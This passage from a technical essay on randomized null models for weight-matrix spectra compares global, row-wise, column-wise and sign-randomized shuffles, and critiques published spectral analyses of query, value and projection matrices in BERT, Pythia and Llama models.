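7. Check whether the top singular vectors sit on a few coordinates.

The choice in step 5 should be made before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a researcher can run all four tests and report only the one that rejects the null hypothesis. Once the choice is fixed, the other three schemes can help diagnose the cause of the result.

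Testing a model with 224 matrices against 19 copies under each of four schemes requires 17,024 randomized matrices. For most of them, only the largest singular value has to be computed. With matrices this large, a 2% difference can give the smallest possible p-value, so the ratio of the original value to the largest null value is more informative than the p-value alone.

Step 6 needs both comparisons because each misses something. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* points out that one outlier among M eigenvalues carries only 1/M of the histogram's mass, so a few outliers can leave the bulk intact. A histogram distance may therefore miss a spike that is obvious in the largest singular value. The largest singular value gives no information about the lower end of the spectrum or weaker directions.

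For step 7, 1/Σᵢuᵢ⁴ is a useful measure of how many coordinates a unit vector u occupies. It equals 1 for a vector with a single nonzero component, n for a vector whose n components have equal magnitude, and about n/3 for a random direction. In a read matrix, a low value for v₁ indicates concentration in a few residual coordinates, and a low value for u₁ indicates concentration in a few neurons. In a write matrix, v₁ corresponds to neurons and u₁ to residual coordinates.

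Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, used a more general test of whether singular vectors look random. They measured the largest gap between the distribution of a vector's components and the Porter-Thomas distribution, and used simulated vectors to obtain p-values. The Porter-Thomas distribution is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m, which the components of a random unit vector of length m nearly follow. In an image classifier with three hidden layers, vectors with singular values above about 2.3 looked non-random. These made up 14.3% of the vectors in the first hidden layer. A Marchenko-Pastur fit gave a similar edge, at about 2.

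This test can miss a single large component, so the largest one is worth checking separately. A component of 0.3 in a unit vector with 1000 components is 9.5 standard deviations from zero, which would essentially never happen by chance. But if the other 999 components look normal, the gap between the distributions is only about 0.01, and the test rejects at the 5% level only when the gap reaches about 0.04. The test can also miss a real spike whose direction happens to have normally distributed components.

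### Diagnosing the cause

We can narrow down the cause of a large singular value by seeing which nulls the original matrix exceeds. The next table extends the results for the six planted structures and adds a check for each case.

| Nulls the original exceeds | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| None | noise, or a few giant entries | look for outliers in the globally shuffled copies |
| Sign only | shifted grand mean | subtract the mean and repeat |
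| Global and row-wise | large columns | column norms and the components of v₁ |
| Global and column-wise | large rows | row norms and the components of u₁ |
| Global, row-wise and column-wise | unequal rows and columns, or a finer pattern of magnitudes | balanced-core shuffle with exact norms |
| Global, column-wise and sign | row means | subtract the row means and repeat |
| Global, row-wise and sign | column means | subtract the column means and repeat |
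| All four | alignment spread over many entries | size of the gap |

The first row needs a separate check, like WeightWatcher's trap count, because a giant entry raises the original and every copy alike.

Trained matrices often mix these causes. Suppose a 1000 by 1000 read matrix has one column five times too large and a balanced signal of strength 100. Its two largest singular values are about 161 and 110. Sign-randomized copies also have one singular value near 161, which comes from the column, but the rest form a bulk that ends near 64. The largest value is therefore about the same in the original and the copies, but the second value of the original is well above that of any copy.

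The counting procedure of Hong and colleagues would miss this signal because it stops at the first failure. Here the largest value fails, so the count is zero.

Dropping the large column and testing the remaining 999 is better than continuing the comparison past the failure, because the false-positive guarantee covers only the first value. Without that column, the largest singular value is about 110, compared with 64 in the sign-flipped copies. The guarantee still holds if the rule for dropping columns depends only on the sizes of the entries, for example "drop any column whose scale is more than 1.4 times the median". Flipping signs does not change those sizes, so the rule drops the same columns from every copy.

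### How much the null should keep

The main argument for a strict null is that each feature it preserves rules out one alternative explanation. Sign randomization preserves every magnitude, so if a matrix scores higher than its sign-randomized copies, neither unequal neurons nor rogue dimensions can fully explain the difference. If it scores higher than only its globally shuffled copies, either could still explain it.

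A strict null also costs little power when the signal is spread evenly, as the planted examples showed.

But training may put important structure in the magnitudes of a few rows, columns or entries, which sign randomization leaves intact. Flattening the relative scales of the query and key channels in Ding's model increased its loss, and the extreme weights behind massive activations in Llama 2 7B are in a few rows of the down projection. A null that keeps every magnitude also keeps this structure, so a researcher who finds no difference from the null would be wrong to report "no learned structure", even though the test is valid.

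Unequal scales also have some structure. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight. Ding found that one factor per row and one per column explained a median of 92% of the variance in the logarithm of this average. At step 10,000, factors that indexed the same channels in different matrices had a median correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for factors that indexed different channels. These results come from a single run and do not show that the optimizer created the differences in weight scale, but they suggest that training acts on whole channels in a regular way.

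Some newer training methods give channel scale an even larger role. Ding cites Velikanov and colleagues (2026), who gave each row and column its own learnable multiplier and found that this widened the distribution of row norms in the attention-input and gate matrices. A global shuffle would probably lead researchers to attribute more of the spectrum to structure in such models than in ordinary ones.

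The disagreement is mostly about wording. It is legitimate to report either that the singular values exceed what these magnitudes produce with random signs, or that they exceed what these entries produce in random positions. If the original value is 164, the global null gives 64 and the sign null gives 161, then the magnitudes and their positions account for nearly all of the excess over the global null. Reporting all three numbers lets readers see this, whether or not they count channel scale as learned structure.

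A weight matrix may contain something the network learned even if its test statistic exceeds none of the null distributions. Staats and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with some labels shuffled. Removing intermediate singular values lowered accuracy on the training set, so these values helped the networks memorize the wrong labels. Yet the corresponding singular vectors looked random.

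### Query matrices in three language models

Staats and colleagues (2024) compared each weight matrix in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with a Marchenko-Pastur curve for noise of a single variance. In all three models, they found larger outliers in the query matrices than in the attention output matrices, whose spectra stayed closer to the curve. They interpret this as stronger feature learning in the query matrices, a claim that needs a more specific null.

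If a matrix has no very large entries and no large mean, a single-variance curve is nearly the same null as a global shuffle. Comparing the query spectra with this curve therefore shows that they differ from what the same entries would produce in random positions. Unequal row scales could explain part of the difference.

The table gives the percentage by which unequal rows raise the largest singular value of a square noise matrix, based on the final row widths in Ding's models. It compares the earlier two-group estimates with estimates that assume log-normal row scales.

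| Row width | Two groups | Bell curve, 512 rows | Bell curve, 4096 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.174 (query) | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.231 (key) | 7% | 15% | 25% |

These are estimates from large-matrix formulas, not measurements of BERT, Pythia or Llama. Under the bell-curve assumption, a bigger matrix gives higher values because its largest rows are more extreme.

An increase of 7%, or even 25%, cannot explain a singular value at twice the bulk edge. It could explain many values just above the edge, so the number of outliers is less reliable evidence than the size of the largest one. Unequal scale also doesn't clearly explain the difference between query and attention output matrices, because the attention output columns in Ding's runs were about as unequal as the query rows until late in training.

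Individual large columns, such as those Dewage and colleagues flagged in the query matrices of Llama models, are a more serious alternative explanation for the big spikes, although the columns' exact sizes are unknown.

To support their interpretation, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's input activations. They then measured the overlap between each right singular vector of the weights and the closest eigenvector of that covariance, where 1 means the same direction. For BERT's up projection in block 10, the vectors of the outlying singular values had overlaps above 0.5, while the best match for a random vector in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. The query matrix in Llama's block 10 also had high overlaps for its outliers, but the attention output matrix in Pythia's block 10 had neither outliers nor notable overlaps.

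This overlap is much stronger evidence than the spectrum alone, because noise in the weights would not be expected to match the data. But it does not distinguish alignment from column scale. If one residual coordinate varies far more than the others, the leading eigenvector of the covariance lies almost along that coordinate. If the matching column of the weight matrix is also large, the top right singular vector lies almost along it too. The overlap is then close to 1 because of a single coordinate. Checking how many coordinates each overlapping vector occupies would show whether this happened.

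A removal experiment has the same limitation. Staats and colleagues sorted Pythia's singular values into ten groups by size, then zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth always increased perplexity substantially. This shows that the model depends on those directions, but it would also depend on a direction that consisted of one important column.

In the up and down projections, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing groups of intermediate values. Some of these small values lay below the lower limit of the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and their singular vectors overlapped with the input activity. A test based only on the largest singular value would miss these small values.

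Unequal row or column scales also reduce the lower limit of the singular values expected from noise. For a 4096 by 1024 matrix of unit-variance noise, the singular values lie between 32 and 96. The lower limit drops to about 30.4 if the rows fall into two groups of different scale with a width of 0.231, and to about 27 if the columns do instead. Singular values slightly below 32 therefore do not show learning without the overlap data.

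### Attention outliers and the effect of matrix shape

Dewage and colleagues also used a single noise variance. Their estimate of it is too low for a square matrix and affects two results besides the outlier counts for query matrices.

They report the share of each matrix's summed squared singular values that lies above the threshold. In Llama 2 7B, this share averages 79% for the value and attention output matrices and 88% for the query matrices. They take this as a sign of concentrated structure, but with the usual formula for the edge, a square matrix of pure noise would give about 72%. The query matrices still stand out, but the value and attention output matrices are close to noise on this measure.

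Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, makes the value matrix smaller. Value matrices average 1,392 outliers in Llama 2 7B, which does not use it, and 219 in Llama 3 8B, which does. Dewage and colleagues suggest that value matrices are less structured under grouped-query attention.

Matrix shape alone could produce this drop, as the estimates for pure noise show.

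| Value matrix | Size | Outliers reported | Outliers expected from noise | Share of squares reported | Share expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4096 by 4096 | 1,392 | about 1,290 | 79% | about 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1024 by 4096 | 219 | about 137 | 43% | about 25% |

The count for noise falls by a factor of about nine, more than the reported factor of about six. Relative to noise of the same shape, Llama 3's value matrices deviate more than Llama 2's, which is the opposite of the original interpretation. Even a global shuffle, the least strict of the four nulls, would have revealed this, because it preserves the matrix's shape and overall variance.

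Their removal experiments do not justify the threshold. Setting every outlier singular value in Mistral 7B's attention matrices to zero reduced accuracy on three benchmarks to near chance, but this removed about a third of all the singular values, including the largest. The comparison, run on Llama 1 and 2, removed the same number of smaller values or somewhat fewer. Any cutoff that separated large values from small ones would probably have given a similar contrast.

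The singular values below the threshold were not all noise either. Removing 7,013 of them from the value matrices of Llama 3 8B, about a fifth of those matrices' total, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%, which is chance level.

### When a single variance is enough

Some uses of a noise threshold do not need a stricter null. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) wanted to compress image classifiers by keeping only the singular values above the noise. They modelled each weight matrix as a signal plus noise with the same variance in every entry, and compared two ways to estimate that variance. One matches the middle of the spectrum to the theoretical curve, and the other fits the curve to a smoothed histogram.

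The two methods usually gave similar results. In the second layer of a small network trained on MNIST, they kept 20 and 17 of 512 singular values. The gap was larger in the first layer of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, where they kept 226 and 260 of 1,024. When Nishikawa and colleagues compressed every layer of a modified LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, both methods gave an accuracy of 76.3%.

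Both methods assume equal variance, so their agreement does not test that assumption. This hardly matters for compression, because a large column may be worth keeping whether or not it aligns with anything, and test accuracy shows directly whether the threshold worked. But a count of 226 would be weak evidence that 226 directions contain correlated weights. The experiments also used only small image networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, so they offer little guidance on transformers trained with Adam.

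Other claims need only a global shuffle as a control, but were made without one. *Sign Lock-In* split weight matrices into signs and magnitudes and found that low-rank matrices approximate the magnitudes much better than the signs. Part of this gap would appear in any random matrix, because magnitudes are never negative and so have a large mean. For Gaussian noise, a constant matrix captures 64% of the summed squared magnitudes, while no rank-one matrix captures much of a matrix of random signs. Comparing the magnitudes with a shuffled copy would show how much of the gap comes from training.

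A search of preprints found no study that runs all four randomizations on the same language model. Pythia would suit such a study because its initial weights are public and several of the studies discussed here have already measured its scales, activations or spectra.

### What no spectral null can test

Reordering whole columns leaves every singular value unchanged, so it was a coding error in the shuffles discussed earlier. Kumar and Najan (2026) use this operation deliberately in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* They study language models that predict a small network's outputs from its raw weights. Such a model might carry out the network's computation or rely on statistical regularities in the weights, such as their norms and spectra.

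Their C2 control permutes the columns of a network's final linear layer and leaves everything else unchanged. Each hidden unit then gets the output weights that another unit had, which usually changes the function the network computes. The layer keeps its singular values, entries and row norms, and its column norms only change order.

In 24 small networks with four inputs, eight hidden units and three output classes, the chosen permutations changed the predicted class for a median of 87% of random inputs. C2 changed accuracy by at least half a percentage point in 49 of 60 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Every spectral test of a single layer would still give the same result before and after, apart from random variation between copies.

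Neither a large spike nor a tiny p-value shows which function a network computes, let alone whether it is the right one. The spectrum of one matrix doesn't capture how its channels connect to those of the next matrix.

Kumar and Najan also show that a control can be valid but uninformative. C2 distinguishes recognition from computation only if recognition could have succeeded on the original network and would give a different answer on the altered one. None of the natural settings they tested met all their conditions. In the CIFAR-10 networks, for example, weight statistics helped predict accuracy, but swapping two random columns had almost the same effect on accuracy as the chosen permutation (correlation 0.975). A model could therefore predict the new accuracy without following the specific change.

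They then built networks in which a simple rule based on the unchanged statistics predicted most outputs. On inputs where C2 changed the answer, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time, so in this setting it was following the altered computation.

A shuffled null is useful against an alternative explanation only if that explanation would have produced a different result. We can check this by running the whole procedure on noise with the measured row and column scales, and again with a planted signal.

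Claims about how two layers work together need a null that acts on the connection between them. Suppose W₁ writes to a set of hidden channels and W₂ reads from them. If cₖ is column k of W₂ and rₖ is row k of W₁, with rₖ written as a row vector, then

W₂W₁ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

Randomly permuting the columns of W₂ preserves both spectra and breaks the pairing. But training strongly correlates the scales of paired columns and rows, and the permutation destroys that correlation too. Giving each term in the sum a random sign avoids this because it preserves the size of every term as well as both spectra. An excess over these copies would therefore mean that different channels reinforce one another. This would test the weights but give only a rough guide to the function they compute, because the product ignores any activation function between the layers and, for attention heads, the result depends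 on the choice of channel coordinates.
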